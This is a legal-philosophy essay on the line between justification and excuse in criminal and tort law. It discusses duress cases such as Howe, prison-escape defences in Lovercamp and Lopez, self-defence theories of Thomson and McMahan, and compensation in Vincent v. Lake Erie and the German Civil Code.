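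Wilson's test fits the twins well, since the surgeons owed duties to both patients, and the English judges cited *Perka*. It also resolves much of Dickson's worry, because a court would be choosing between duties the law already imposes rather than between policies. But the test seems too narrow for the case of the sluice above the valley. The dam's engineer has a duty to protect the people below it. A hiker who found the sluice unattended and knew the risks equally well would probably have no such duty. On Wilson's view, he could at best be excused for doing what the engineer would be justified in doing. The lesser-evil test treats them alike, which seems right unless, as Thorburn might say, the hiker had no right to make the decision.

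### Dying rather than killing

English law had long refused duress as a defence to murder, at least for the person who did the killing. In *Lynch* (1975), the accused had driven gunmen to a place where they murdered a policeman. He said that they would have shot him if he had refused. A majority of the House of Lords held that he could plead duress. Lord Morris thought it would be "censorious and inhumane" for the law to ignore the plight of someone who must obey or die. Fletcher reads the case as a rejection of the idea that courts should punish such people to make others braver.

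The decision did not clearly cover someone who kills with his own hands. In *Abbott* (1976), a case from Trinidad, a member of a commune had helped to kill a woman on its leader's orders. The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from Trinidad, refused him the defence of duress. Courts then had to distinguish a driver from a killer, although a driver may contribute more to a murder than someone who holds the victim down.

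In *Howe* (1987), the House of Lords overruled *Lynch* and held that duress is no defence to murder, whether the defendant kills or only helps. Two young men had taken part in two killings on the orders of an older, more violent man. The Lords reasoned in part that duress is a kind of necessity, so it could not be a defence to murder unless *Dudley and Stephens* was wrong. They also said that the law should protect innocent lives, and Lord Hailsham denied that an ordinary person is incapable of heroism when ordered to take an innocent life.

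The first two arguments are mainly about justification. They may show that nobody is permitted to save himself by killing an innocent person, but Lord Morris had not denied this. He was asking what the law could fairly demand of a terrified man. Only Hailsham's point that ordinary people are capable of heroism addresses that question, and even if he is right, it is not obviously fair to convict them of murder for not being heroes.

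The rule in *Howe* also has a strange effect on the driver at gunpoint. English courts allow duress as a defence to deliberately causing serious injury, but someone who intends serious injury and causes death is guilty of murder. The driver can therefore be acquitted if she breaks the cyclist's leg, but has no defence if he dies of complications a week later, even though her choice and the threat were the same.

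Australia's federal code allows duress as a defence to murder. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the committee that drafted the model for the code found no principled reason to exclude murder. It thought that requiring a reasonable belief in the threat and a reasonable response to it would prevent people from using the defence lightly.

### Is it ever right to give in?

Peter Westen and James Mangiafico argued in a 2003 article, *The Criminal Defense of Duress*, that duress is a justification. In *Reflections on Joshua Dressler's Understanding Criminal Law*, Westen says more cautiously that it is "typically" one. The state of mind of people who act under duress gives this view some support. In *Does Duress Justify or Excuse?* (2018), Westen observes that most commentators call duress an excuse, yet it looks nothing like insanity, infancy, involuntary intoxication or mistake.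 Those defences all involve something the person could not properly understand or control, whereas a driver acting at gunpoint understands her situation and chooses rationally.

The standard of reasonable firmness also supports this view. An unusually timid driver can't plead her own timidity, because under section 2.09 the jury must compare her with someone as firm as society may expect her to be. If the jury finds that such a person would have hit the cyclist, it is difficult to maintain that the driver should have refused. And if it isn't true that she should have refused, what she did seems to have been permissible, even if it was not the lesser evil. The law already lets people give their own interests some priority, for example by not requiring a householder to retreat from an intruder.

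Official rationales for the defence do not settle whether duress is a justification or an excuse. In its commentary, the American Law Institute asks whether judges "should and could" have resisted. A judge who denies that he should have resisted is describing a justification, while one who denies only that he could have is describing an excuse. The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes on its duress section says that the law should not condemn what most people would do. That sounds more like an excuse, since most people sometimes do what they shouldn't.

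In *Duress Is Not a Justification*, Huigens (2004) disagreed with Westen and Mangiafico. Gardner's theory provides one reply to them. He thinks all excuses depend on whether a person lived up to what others may demand of her, so an objective standard doesn't show that a defense is a justification. The driver may have shown as much courage as anyone could ask and still have done the wrong thing. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* adds that theorists usually classify duress as an excuse because we disapprove of the coerced act and don't want others to copy it.

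The two pedestrians make this reply persuasive. A jury might well decide that a reasonably firm person would have run them down, but it would be hard to tell their families that the driver did them no wrong. Westen's own definition of justification also counts against him, since he says that justified harms are those that society does not regret, all things considered, and society would surely regret losing two people to save one. His "typically" may allow for such cases. If so, he disagrees with the usual view mostly about cases like the cyclist, and duress as a whole is neither a justification nor an excuse.

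### Greenawalt's unclear border

Greenawalt argued in *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984) that the law should not try to separate the two completely. Hurd (1999) sets out Greenawalt's argument in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* before criticising it. In ordinary speech, an act is justified if it was warranted, meaning that the person had good reasons for it at the time, and excused if it was unwarranted but the person is not to blame. Greenawalt thinks these ideas are clear enough for many cases, and that the law would be demanding more precision than they can support if it tried to sharpen them. He thinks the attempt would lead legislators to argue over labels and make jurors' work harder.

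He supports this by showing that the usual tests misclassify some cases. On one test, an act is justified only if others may not stop it. But suppose John attacks Mike with a knife, and Mike draws his own knife in self-defence. Arnold, who is much stronger than either of them, may grab their wrists and disarm them both, even though Mike was justified. On another test, an act is justified only if nobody has a right against it. But an officer with a valid warrant and strong evidence that Megan committed murder is justified in arresting her, even if she is innocent and has a right not to be arrested.

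Another test treats justifications as objective and excuses as personal. Duress is a good counterexample, because the standard of reasonable firmness is largely objective. Greenawalt gives practical reasons for this standard. If jurors had to ask only what the particular defendant could bear, they would struggle to answer, some defendants would feign weakness, and people tempted to give in would have less reason to resist. Self-defence, in his view, has a personal element, because someone who shoots without knowing that she is under attack is not justified.

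Hurd replies that legal terms need not follow everyday speech, and that the difficulty disappears if we separate wrongdoing from culpability. Like Robinson, she thinks the agent's beliefs don't affect whether an act is justified. For her, an act is justified if the best moral theory permits it. This gives a clear answer about reasonable mistakes but helps less with duress, where there may be no mistake. To classify the driver who hits the cyclist, we would have to know how far the best moral theory lets people put their own lives before a stranger's leg. Moral philosophers disagree about that at least as much as lawyers disagree about duress.

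Greenawalt doubts only that we can draw a precise line between justification and excuse. If he is right, the distinction still works where the reasons are one-sided. Driving through the wall is justified, and killing the two pedestrians is at most excusable. But it becomes doubtful that every defence can be classified wholly as a justification or wholly as an excuse. As Chin notes, even scholars who call a defence an excuse admit that justified conduct can satisfy it, and those who call a defence a justification admit that excused conduct can. It therefore seems better to classify acts than defences.

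A legislature could then do roughly what the *Model Penal Code* did. According to *Justification versus Excuse*, the code's drafters doubted that they could draw sensible lines and thought that trying would complicate the code more than it was worth. A jury could acquit the driver who hit the cyclist without agreeing on whether she was justified, but the acquittal would not settle whether the cyclist had to let her hit him.

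## Who may resist the act and who may help it

On the usual view, if the driver at gunpoint is justified in hitting the cyclist, the cyclist may not use force to stop her, and a passer-by may help her. If she is only excused, the cyclist may fight her off, and a passer-by who helps her needs his own excuse. Theorists who think the distinction matters after an acquittal often mention these consequences first.

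Fletcher derives the rules on who may resist and who may help from the premise that justifications are universal and excuses are personal. As he explains in *Excuse*, a justification makes an act right in the circumstances, and the circumstances are the same for everyone who knows about them. If a woman may break a strangler's arm, so may anyone else close enough to do it. An excuse depends on the pressure or confusion that affected one person. If a bystander helps that person while under no pressure himself, he has freely chosen to help with something wrong.

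The rule about resistance holds because the law allows self-defence only against unlawful force. According to *Justification*, someone who fights off a police officer making a valid arrest can't claim self-defence, because the officer's force is justified and therefore lawful. An insane attacker's force is unlawful even though he is not to blame, so his victim may fight back.

The American *Model Penal Code* works in the same way. Under section 3.04, a person may use force that she believes is "immediately necessary" to protect herself against "unlawful force". Section 3.11 defines force as unlawful if it is a crime or a civil wrong, or would be one but for a defence that does not amount to a privilege to use the force. Its examples include duress, youth, mental incapacity and diplomatic status, so a waiter may use force to defend himself against a diplomat who punches him. New Jersey (2024)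 has enacted the definition almost word for word.

The examples also include the absence of intent or negligence. If a careful driver's brakes fail and her car rolls towards a pedestrian, she has done nothing that needs an excuse, but the Code apparently lets him use force against her. His right to resist depends on her having no privilege to run him over, not on her having done wrong.

An accomplice takes part in someone else's crime, so if an insane attacker commits no crime, a man who shouts encouragement to him seems not to be an accomplice. The Code can treat the attacker as the innocent instrument of whoever caused him to act, but shouting encouragement rarely causes an attack. Fletcher prefers to count an unjustified attack as a crime for this purpose, even if the attacker has an excuse. On this view, the man who shouted is an accomplice, but someone who hands a gun to a woman defending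 herself is not.

### The prisoner, the guard and the helicopter

Prison escapes test both rules, because a guard usually wants to stop the prisoner and a friend sometimes wants to help her. Marsha Lovercamp and another woman were inmates of a California rehabilitation centre. By their account, for two and a half months a group of inmates had threatened them with violence if they refused to have sex, and complaining to the authorities had achieved nothing. One day ten or fifteen of the group confronted the two women and, after a fight, said they would see them again. The women fled and got as far as a hayfield a few yards away. The trial judge kept this evidence from the jury, which convicted them.

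In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment and allowed a defence to escape on five conditions:

1. The prisoner faces a specific threat of death, forcible sexual attack or substantial bodily injury in the immediate future.
2. She has no time to complain to the authorities, or earlier complaints have been futile.
3. She has no time or opportunity to go to court.
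4. She uses no force against prison staff or other innocent people.
5. She reports to the authorities as soon as she is safe.

The court called this defence "necessity", but it also quoted an eighteenth-century treatise, according to which a prisoner's need to save himself from a burning jail "excuseth the felony". An earlier California court had weighed the two harms and decided that escape was worse than the threatened sexual assault. The *Lovercamp* court instead asked whether escape was the only reasonable choice left, a test that either a justified or an excused person might pass. Most modern courts allow some defence of this kind, according to the textbook section *Escape from Intolerable Prison Conditions*, but they disagree about whether the prisoner should plead necessity or duress.

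Fletcher thinks a prisoner's escape can be excused but not justified, because guards may resist it. Guards may use force against unlawful challenges to the order of a prison, but not against lawful ones, such as a prisoner's official transfer to another place. If an escape were justified, it would be lawful, and a guard who knew why the prisoner was running would have to let her go. Fletcher expects most people to think that the guard has a right, and even a duty, to stop her. He concedes that some theorists would want to call the escape justified if the prison were on fire.

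An obvious objection is that he calls the prisoner excused because he wants the guard to have a right to resist her. This reasoning is legitimate if we are already sure that nobody may resist a justified act. But then we can't explain the guard's right by saying that the prisoner is only excused, because we used that right as evidence that she is excused.

Husak (1989), in *Justifications and the Criminal Liability of Accessories*, makes a similar complaint about Fletcher's defence of the rule itself. Fletcher argued that the law can't suppress violence unless it specifies whose side people should take in a fight. Husak replies that this assumes we can use the distinction to decide who may intervene, which is the point in dispute. He also doubts that the law has to prefer one side in every quarrel.

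The *Model Penal Code* suggests another way Fletcher's inference might fail. It lets a guard use any force, including deadly force, that he believes is immediately necessary to prevent an escape from prison, with no exception for prisoners who are justified in escaping. Read literally, the provision gives the guard his own justification, based on his job and his beliefs. If he can have one, we can't infer from his right to stop a prisoner whether she was justified in escaping.

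A federal judge in California reasoned in the opposite direction, first deciding whether the prisoner's claim was a justification or an excuse and then what that meant for the man who helped her. Ronald McIntosh, a federal prisoner, disappeared during an unescorted transfer between prisons. Eight days later he landed a helicopter in the recreation yard of the prison holding his girlfriend, Samantha Lopez, and flew away with her. The authorities caught them ten days later. Lopez said that she had fled because of threats to her life.

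McIntosh wanted the judge to tell the jury that if it acquitted Lopez on this ground, it must also acquit him of helping her. The prosecution said the jury could still convict him. The order of the U.S. District Court in *United States v. Lopez* (1987) starts from the rule that a helper may be guilty even if the main offender is not convicted, but only if someone committed a crime. It then follows Fletcher and Robinson. A sane getaway driver is guilty of helping an insane bank robber, but someone who helps to burn a firebreak that will save a town is not guilty.

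Lopez's case fitted neither ordinary duress, because nobody had ordered her to escape, nor traditional necessity, because the danger came from people rather than natural forces. The judge chose necessity because Lopez claimed that she had made the correct choice, not that fear had overwhelmed her will. Since the court classed necessity as a justification, her escape would not be a crime if the jury accepted her defence, and McIntosh was therefore entitled to his instruction.

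So the helper's liability did depend on whether the defence was classed as a justification or an excuse, although the prosecution had made the question easier by agreeing that Lopez's defence was one of necessity. The ruling covered only the charge that McIntosh had aided her escape, and he was also charged with air piracy and using a weapon. He tried to plead necessity himself to all three charges. The judge allowed the defence for the escape but not for the other two charges, because McIntosh had not shown that he lacked a lawful alternative to those crimes. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals in *United States v. Samantha D. Lopez*, both were convicted at trial, McIntosh on all three charges.

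McIntosh had two defences open to him. His own required him to have a well-grounded fear for Lopez's safety, but the instruction he obtained did not mention what he knew. A man who had flown in only because he missed his girlfriend would have benefited from it too, much as Jill would benefit from a murder plot she had never heard of on a deeds theory. Husak notes that a helper may have to know of the justifying circumstances and act because of them, and Fletcher and Gardner would surely insist on something like this.

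Fletcher and the judge classified much the same defence differently. Fletcher called it an excuse because he was considering what the guard may do. The judge, who was considering the prisoner's own claim, called it a justification and cleared her helper. Many people will find both results attractive. A guard should be able to stop a woman who is climbing the fence, and a friend who gets her away from rapists should not be a criminal. Under the standard rules, no single label gives both results.

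The conflict is smaller if we ask what the guard will do after he catches her. If he takes her to a safe cell, she no longer needs to escape and has no defence if she runs again. If he means to return her to the people who are threatening her, it is hard to see what right he has to stop her, just as he would have no right to push her back into a fire. *Lovercamp*'s fourth condition forbids her to use force against either guard, which suggests that she may leave but the guards need not step aside. Her permission lasts only as long as the danger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* likewise treats a genuine effort to return to custody, once the pressure has ended, as indispensable to the defence.

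American law is also inconsistent about whether the defence is universal. The judge in McIntosh's case let him rely on a danger to Lopez, but California's standard instruction on escape mentions only threats to the prisoner who escapes. In *People v. Sarnie* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), the defence lawyer asked the trial judge to merge the escape instruction with the general instruction on necessity so that Sarnie could argue he was protecting his son. If fleeing a deadly threat is justified, it is difficult to see why only the person under threat should be able to use the defence.

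### Helpers with no reason of their own

Husak accepts the standard rule in easy cases but thinks it does not hold in general, because justified acts need only be permissible. Suppose a runaway tram is about to kill a baby, and her mother diverts it onto a track where it will kill a stranger. Husak thinks the mother acts permissibly, since the law should not require her to sacrifice her child. Now suppose a man who knows none of them helps her divert the tram. He would lose no more if the baby died than if the stranger did, so he has no comparable reason to prefer the baby. Husak concludes that the mother's justification does not justify his help.

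Fletcher could say that the mother is only excused, in which case the ordinary rule already convicts the man at the lever. Husak replies that an excuse would imply that she had a duty to let her baby die and blamelessly failed to perform it, and he doubts that such a duty exists. His doubt is plausible when one life is exchanged for another. He says much the same about a mother who kills two people to save her daughter, which is harder to accept for the same reason that the driver's killing of two pedestrians seemed unjustified. But his argument needs only one case in which people may favour themselves or their families, and the rule that a householder need not retreat from an intruder looks like one.

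Some justifications that belong to a particular person don't raise this problem. The *Model Penal Code* lets parents use moderate force to discipline their children, and it gives the same defence to anyone acting at a parent's request. A passer-by can't decide to discipline a stranger's child, but a babysitter may if the parents have asked her to. A parent can share this authority with a babysitter, but not her reason for preferring her own child to someone else's.

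In Husak's harder example, a father's son will get a bloody nose unless the father burgles a house. A sympathetic friend, whom nobody has threatened, lends him a ladder. Most theorists would call the father's defence duress, classify duress as an excuse and convict the friend. Husak would ask whether friendship permits the friend to favour the boy over the owner of the house, and if so, by how much. He doesn't answer, and admits that a full solution would need a theory of special relationships. Until there is one, courts may prefer a cruder rule that lets them reach a verdict.

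Helpers may also be unable to tell what sort of defence the other person has. In *People v. Young* (1962), a man who in good faith helped someone struggling with a plain-clothes policeman was guilty of assault because the policeman was making an arrest. Husak thinks such rules discourage people from intervening, which is not always what we want. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a helper's liability depends on the facts as he believes them to be, so the man would probably have been acquitted.

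The same relationships affect who may resist. In one example, a householder is about to shoot a woman who is attacking her in her home. The householder could safely leave by the back door, but she has no duty to retreat, so the shooting would be justified. The attacker's husband drags the householder out of the door against her will, and nobody dies. Husak thinks that his marriage to the attacker might make this permissible, even if a stranger would have had to respect the householder's choice.

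### The pilot and the villagers

In Husak's simplest counterexample, two passengers on the *Titanic* reach the last place in a lifeboat at the same moment and fight over it. Both seem to act permissibly, and a bystander may have no reason to help either. Fletcher could reply that both passengers can try to take the place at once, and that only their both succeeding is impossible. Husak finds it arbitrary to restrict Fletcher's principle to successful acts. The restriction would also make the principle much less useful, since people usually need to know whose side to take before anyone has succeeded.

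The bomber case is harder because the two sides are not in the same position. Westen's five villagers fired on a bomber crew in revenge, without realising that the bombs would have killed them and saved a hundred other civilians. Suppose instead that they know all the facts. The pilot is attacking a military target in a just war, the villagers' deaths are an unavoidable side effect, and the raid is justified. The villagers have no time to escape, but on the standard view they must not use their anti-aircraft gun.

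Philosophers often ask in such cases whether the attacker is "liable" to defensive force, meaning that his own conduct has cost him the right not to be harmed in defence of others. Conduct matters less in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991), which argued that a threatened person may kill someone who will otherwise violate her right not to be killed, whether or not he is at fault. The threatened person may therefore kill an insane attacker, and even an innocent man whom a villain has pushed off a cliff and who will crush her when he lands.

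In *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994), Michael Otsuka objected that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is. If we may not kill a bystander to save ourselves, he argued, we may not kill the falling man or the insane attacker either. This argument does not settle the pilot's case, because the pilot knows what he is doing and is responsible for it.

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan also based liability on responsibility, but he meant responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm. A person can be responsible for such a threat without being to blame for it, like the soldier at the checkpoint who reasonably mistakes a motorist for a bomber. A person whose act is justified by the facts is not liable.

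| Attacker | On the standard view, may the victim resist? | For Thomson, has the attacker lost his right not to be killed? | For McMahan, has he lost it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insane attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soldier making a reasonable mistake | Yes, if he is only excused | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot on a justified raid | No | Apparently yes | No |

Thomson's theory seems to make the pilot liable because the villagers have done nothing to lose their own rights. Critics regard this as a serious problem, which Adam Hosein later addressed in *Are Justified Aggressors a Threat to the Rights Theory of Self-Defense?* (2014). One possible reply uses Thomson's own distinction between violating a right and infringing it permissibly. If the pilot only infringes the villagers' rights, he need not lose his. But his act would still kill them, and it isn't obvious why a good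 cause that does nothing for them should take away their right to fight back.

McMahan's theory leaves more room for the villagers to resist than the table suggests. The pilot has kept his right to life, but the villagers have kept theirs too, so it does not follow that they must wait for the bombs. Perhaps they may prefer their own lives, as the mother in Husak's example prefers her baby's. Dressler took a similar view of the innocent person whose death would save a thousand children. The main difficulty is that by stopping the raid, the villagers would prevent the rescue of a hundred people, though they would not be killing them.

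If the villagers may fire, their permission is narrow. A neutral anti-aircraft crew would have no special reason to prefer five strangers to a hundred, and should leave the pilot alone. The villagers would then be justified in resisting a justified act, and nobody would be allowed to help them, which would break both standard rules. Fletcher can avoid this by saying that the villagers are only excused, but they would then have a legal duty to let themselves be killed.

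The rule against resisting justified acts is much more secure when the person who suffers the harm has created the danger. A strangler can't claim self-defence against the woman who is breaking his arm, because he can save the arm by letting go. The villagers can't avoid the harm so easily, and neither can the innocent child in another of Thomson's examples, whom attackers have strapped to the front of their tank. Husak assumes that the person they are attacking may fire an anti-tank gun, although this will kill the child. Few people would tell the child's father that he must not try to spoil the shot.

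### How much force, and against whom

The victim of an unjustified act is not always allowed to resist it. Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code forbids a person to use force to resist an arrest that she knows a police officer is making, even if the arrest is unlawful, because a court can release her later and a fight may leave somebody dead. In most other cases the victim is allowed to resist, but only within limits.

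Force must be necessary, so a person may not use a harsher method when a milder one would work just as well. Someone who locks an attacker in a room must let him out as soon as she knows she safely can, unless he is under arrest. The force must also be proportionate, so deadly force is allowed only against the gravest threats. The Code does not allow deadly force by anyone who provoked the fight in order to kill or seriously injure the other person.

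Finally, the danger must be imminent. Fletcher says that without this requirement, self-defence could become a cover for revenge or for attacks on people who might be dangerous one day. Under the Code's slightly different wording, force must be immediately necessary, but the harm need not be about to happen. For example, a hostage whose captors plan to kill her next week may need to use force today if that is her only chance to overpower the guard.

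These limits are the same whether the attacker is a murderer or insane, but people often think that a defender should show more restraint towards someone who is not to blame. Fletcher's idea of discounting an attacker's interests supports this view, since an insane attacker's life should be discounted less than a murderer's.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean. A man with a knife is approaching a woman who has a gun. If she shoots, he will die. If she shuts herself in the next room, there is a 5% chance that he will break in and kill her. Suppose that a murderer's life counts for one-fiftieth as much as hers, and an insane man's for half as much:

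- Risk to her if she doesn't shoot: 0.05
- Cost of killing a murderer: 0.02
- Cost of killing an insane man: 0.50

She may shoot the murderer but should hide from the insane man. If she had nowhere to hide and he was certain to kill her (a risk of 1.00), she could shoot him as well. The *Model Penal Code* treats the two attackers alike and requires her to retreat only if she knows that she would be completely safe.

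The weights are invented, and Schopp's example of the six-year-old with the gun showed that discounting can't be the whole explanation of self-defence. Discounting also has the awkward consequence that if three insane men attacked the woman together, their lives would count for 1.50 and she would have to let them kill her. A theory of rights can support a more modest conclusion. The insane man has not chosen to forfeit anything, so it seems fair for the woman to accept some extra danger to spare him, though not to give up her life. A murderer has much less reason to complain if she refuses to take a risk for him.

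### Resisting a risk

Attackers in philosophers' examples usually succeed unless somebody stops them, but the engineer at the reservoir exposes the camper to only a 5% chance of drowning. Suppose the camper has a rifle and sees her walking towards the sluice. He is innocent, as the villagers are, and she is justified, but his case for resisting is much weaker than theirs because the risk to him is so low.

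If the camper shoots her, she dies and the valley can expect six more deaths. If he doesn't, the expected loss is 0.05 of his own life. To make shooting worthwhile, he would have to count his life 140 times as heavily as other people's (7 ÷ 0.05). The villagers would be weighing five certain deaths among themselves against the lives of the pilot and the hundred people he is trying to save, so they would have to count their own lives about 20 times as heavily (101 ÷ 5). That is already a lot to allow, and few people would allow the camper seven times as much. He should use the time to climb out of the gorge.

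A theory based only on facts gives him less guidance. There was a 40% chance that the dam would have held, in which case opening the sluice prevented nothing. If the engineer's justification depends on whether the dam would have failed, so does the camper's right to resist, and neither of them can know. As Husak says of helpers, a rule cannot guide action in practice if it depends on what nobody can find out in time.

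If there were no storm and the engineer opened the sluice only because she wanted to go home early, she would have no justification, and the camper would be allowed to resist. He could push her away from the controls or lock her in her office until he had climbed out, but killing her would be harder to justify. The Code permits deadly force to prevent a crime only if there is a substantial risk that the offender will cause death or serious injury, and it gives no percentage. Under the invented weights, he could kill her if her life counted for as little as a murderer's, since 0.05 is more than 0.02. That seems wrong, which suggests that careless people lose much less of their protection than murderers do.

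Timing is also harder with risks, because someone who waits to see whether a risk will lead to harm usually finds out too late to prevent it. McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly goes out of control and veers towards a pedestrian. Before this happens, the chance of an accident is so small that nobody may stop her from driving. Once the car veers, McMahan thinks she is liable to defensive force, because she chose an activity that she knew could kill someone. On this view, two drivers may take the same risk with the same care, and only the one whose car goes out of control becomes liable.

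Small risks to many people can add up to a large expected harm. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year and drowning 5,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 50. If the owner refuses to repair it, a resident could hardly justify killing him to escape a 1% risk to his own life. But the law also allows people to defend others, and killing the owner to protect the whole town might be proportionate. It would still fail the tests of necessity and imminence, because the resident could call in safety inspectors or go to court, and may have months to do so. If the owner were blocking the way to the only valve that could lower the water on the night of a flood, the resident could push him aside without waiting for a judge.

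## Who owes compensation

Someone who had no right to resist a harm may still want compensation for it. One natural view is that whether compensation is owed depends on the defence. On this view, a justified person did nothing wrong and so owes nothing, while an excused person did wrong and should at least repair the damage. The engineer who opened the sluice would then owe the camper's family nothing, and the driver at gunpoint would owe the pedestrians' families a great deal.

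Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, defends the assumption that excused people owe compensation and justified people do not. Tort law is the part of private law under which people sue those who have injured them. Fletcher argues that an excuse is a judgment about the person who took a risk and does not change the victim's rights. On his view, a justified person had a right to take the risk, so the victim could hardly have a claim against her for taking it. But courts make some justified people pay compensation and do not require some excused people to pay.

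### The ship and the dock

The best-known example is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew finished unloading, around 10 p.m., the wind had reached 50 miles per hour and no tug could reach them. They kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope as it frayed or snapped, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. According to the court record, the dock's owners sued for $1,200 and accused the crew of negligence. The jury put the damage at $500.

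The majority of the judges thought that the crew had shown good judgment and that trying to leave would have been very unwise. They still made the ship's owner pay the 500 dollars, because the crew had deliberately held the ship where it would damage the dock in order to save the ship. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship in the harbour and thrown it against the dock. The majority also imagined the crew taking a valuable cable lying on the dock, and argued that nobody would deny that the crew had to pay for it, however good their reasons.

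Two judges dissented. They regarded the damage as an inevitable accident and thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. They also read the majority as admitting that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and asked why he should have to pay just because the crew had replaced weak ropes. This is a good objection to any rule that makes liability depend on the ropes. But the majority never quite made that admission, and its main point does not depend on it. The crew could have let the ship go at any time and chose not to, which would have been just as true with stronger ropes.

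The majority discussed an earlier Vermont case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a sloop had tied up at a private dock during a storm. The dock owner's representative untied it, the sloop went ashore, and the dock owner had to pay for the damage. The Minnesota judges believed that if the sloop had stayed and damaged the dock, its owner would have owed compensation. A dock owner must therefore let the boat stay, but he can recover the cost of any damage to the dock from the boat's owner.

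### The cabin in the blizzard

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker stranded in the mountains by an unexpected blizzard. He breaks into an empty cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman has a similar example about Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of another diabetic, Carla, after checking that enough will remain for her daily dose. Both writers think that the hiker and Hal were justified but must pay for what they used.

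German law reaches the same result by statute. Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, an owner may not stop someone from interfering with his property if the interference is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is "disproportionately great" compared with the damage to the owner (in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice). The owner can then claim compensation, so the cabin owner would have had to let the hiker in but would not have had to bear the loss himself.

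Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, thinks that philosophers rely far too heavily on the case of the *Reynolds*. Nobody's life seems to have been in danger in Duluth. The crew could replace the ropes safely, and one witness said that at worst the ship would have run aground on a muddy bank. In Christie's view, people who destroy property to save a life owe nothing, and private individuals have no right to destroy someone else's property to save their own property. He also denies that they may use up another person's property against the owner's will, whatever the reason.

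Christie relies partly on an 1877 English case in which the tide drove a grounded ship against a dock, causing more than £2,800 of damage. The House of Lords held that the shipowner was not liable without proof of negligence or wilful damage. But the crew had already left the ship, so nobody was choosing to save it by damaging the dock, and the Minnesota majority would probably have agreed with the decision.

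Christie is right that a case about a ship can't settle what people owe for saving their lives. But his answer is hard to accept if the hiker is comfortably off. The blizzard was nobody's fault, and it is not clear why the furniture's owner should bear the cost instead of the hiker whose life it saved. A destitute hiker would be different, but the law could let him pay later. The Minnesota judges thought that a starving man who takes food should pay for it once he can.

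### When the danger comes from the victim

Few people think that a woman who breaks the arm of a man strangling her should pay his medical bills. Her justification can't be what exempts her, because the crew of the *Reynolds* was also justified and the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. She is exempt because her attacker, unlike the dock's owners, created the danger.

The German Civil Code draws this line for property as well as for people. According to LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, an act required for self-defence is not unlawful. Section 228 adds that someone may damage a thing to ward off a danger it poses, if the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. That person owes nothing unless they caused the danger. Suppose a dog attacks a woman in the street, and she seizes a passer-by's umbrella and breaks it over the dog, injuring it. She owes the dog's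 owner nothing under section 228, but the umbrella's owner can claim the price of a new one under section 904.

The Minnesota judges made the same distinction when they pointed out that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had threatened the ship.

It is harder to say who owes compensation when someone acts on a mistake. German law lets people seize property or detain a debtor who is about to flee, if the authorities can't help in time. Under section 231, someone who does this because she wrongly believes the conditions are met must pay damages, even if she was not negligent. The section does not cover mistaken self-defence, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the motorist at the checkpoint. She posed no danger to anyone, and however reasonable the soldier's mistake was, it is hard to see why her family should bear the whole loss.

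### Why excuses count for less

In April 1932, an insane woman began smashing the furniture in her locked room and threatened to kill anyone who came in. Her nurse went in, afraid that the patient would hurt herself. The patient hit her on the head with a furniture leg. In *McGuire v. Almy* (1937), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a verdict for the nurse. It held that an insane person who intentionally injures someone is liable whenever a sane person would be, as long as she was capable of forming the necessary intention and did form it, even if the intention came from a delusion.

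Insanity is an exemption in Gardner's sense and not an excuse, but one might expect it to be at least as good a reason not to make someone pay. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court listed the reasons that other courts had given for ignoring it:

- Relatives who hope to preserve the patient's property will watch her more carefully.
- A patient who can afford it has to pay for her own keep, so she should also pay for the damage she does.
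- A rich patient should not go on living in comfort while her victim bears the loss.
- Civil courts would rather avoid the disputes about sanity that trouble the criminal courts.

None of these reasons implies that the patient was to blame. The judges conceded that the reasons rest more on public policy and popular ideas of justice than on the logic of civil liability, and that several eminent writers regarded the rule as a relic of medieval law. The arguments about relatives and wealth are also much weaker if the patient is poor and has no family.

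German law begins from the opposite rule. People whose mental disturbance prevents them from exercising free will are not responsible for the damage they do, and neither are children under seven. But under section 829, they must still pay if the victim can't recover from whoever had to supervise them and if fairness requires it in view of both parties' circumstances. The payment must leave them enough to live on. A patient who injures a nurse will therefore often have to pay if the patient is rich and the nurse is poor, but not if it's the other way round. Section 829 reflects the Massachusetts argument about wealth but not the others. The law is less clear elsewhere. Ireland's Law Reform Commission found the law on mentally disabled defendants hard to state with confidence, partly because common law courts had decided so few cases.

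Goldberg (2015), in *Inexcusable Wrongs*, asks why tort law recognizes so few excuses, when criminal law accepts duress and provocation and ordinary morality accepts many more. A driver who has been careful all her life may still have to pay for an injury caused by one slip. Goldberg argues that tort law lets victims hold wrongdoers answerable to them. In Harvard Law School's *John Goldberg on Inexcusable Wrongs, torts and private law*, he says that judges have no authority to excuse a wrongdoer, because the victim should decide whether to accept an excuse. A victim who finds the excuse convincing can choose not to sue.

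This fits the common thought that only the injured person can forgive an injury. But forgiving a debt is different from deciding whether there is one. If a good excuse meant that the driver owed nothing, the victim would have nothing to forgive, so Goldberg needs a further reason to think that an excused driver still owes compensation. The most plausible one is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim has done even less than the driver to deserve it.

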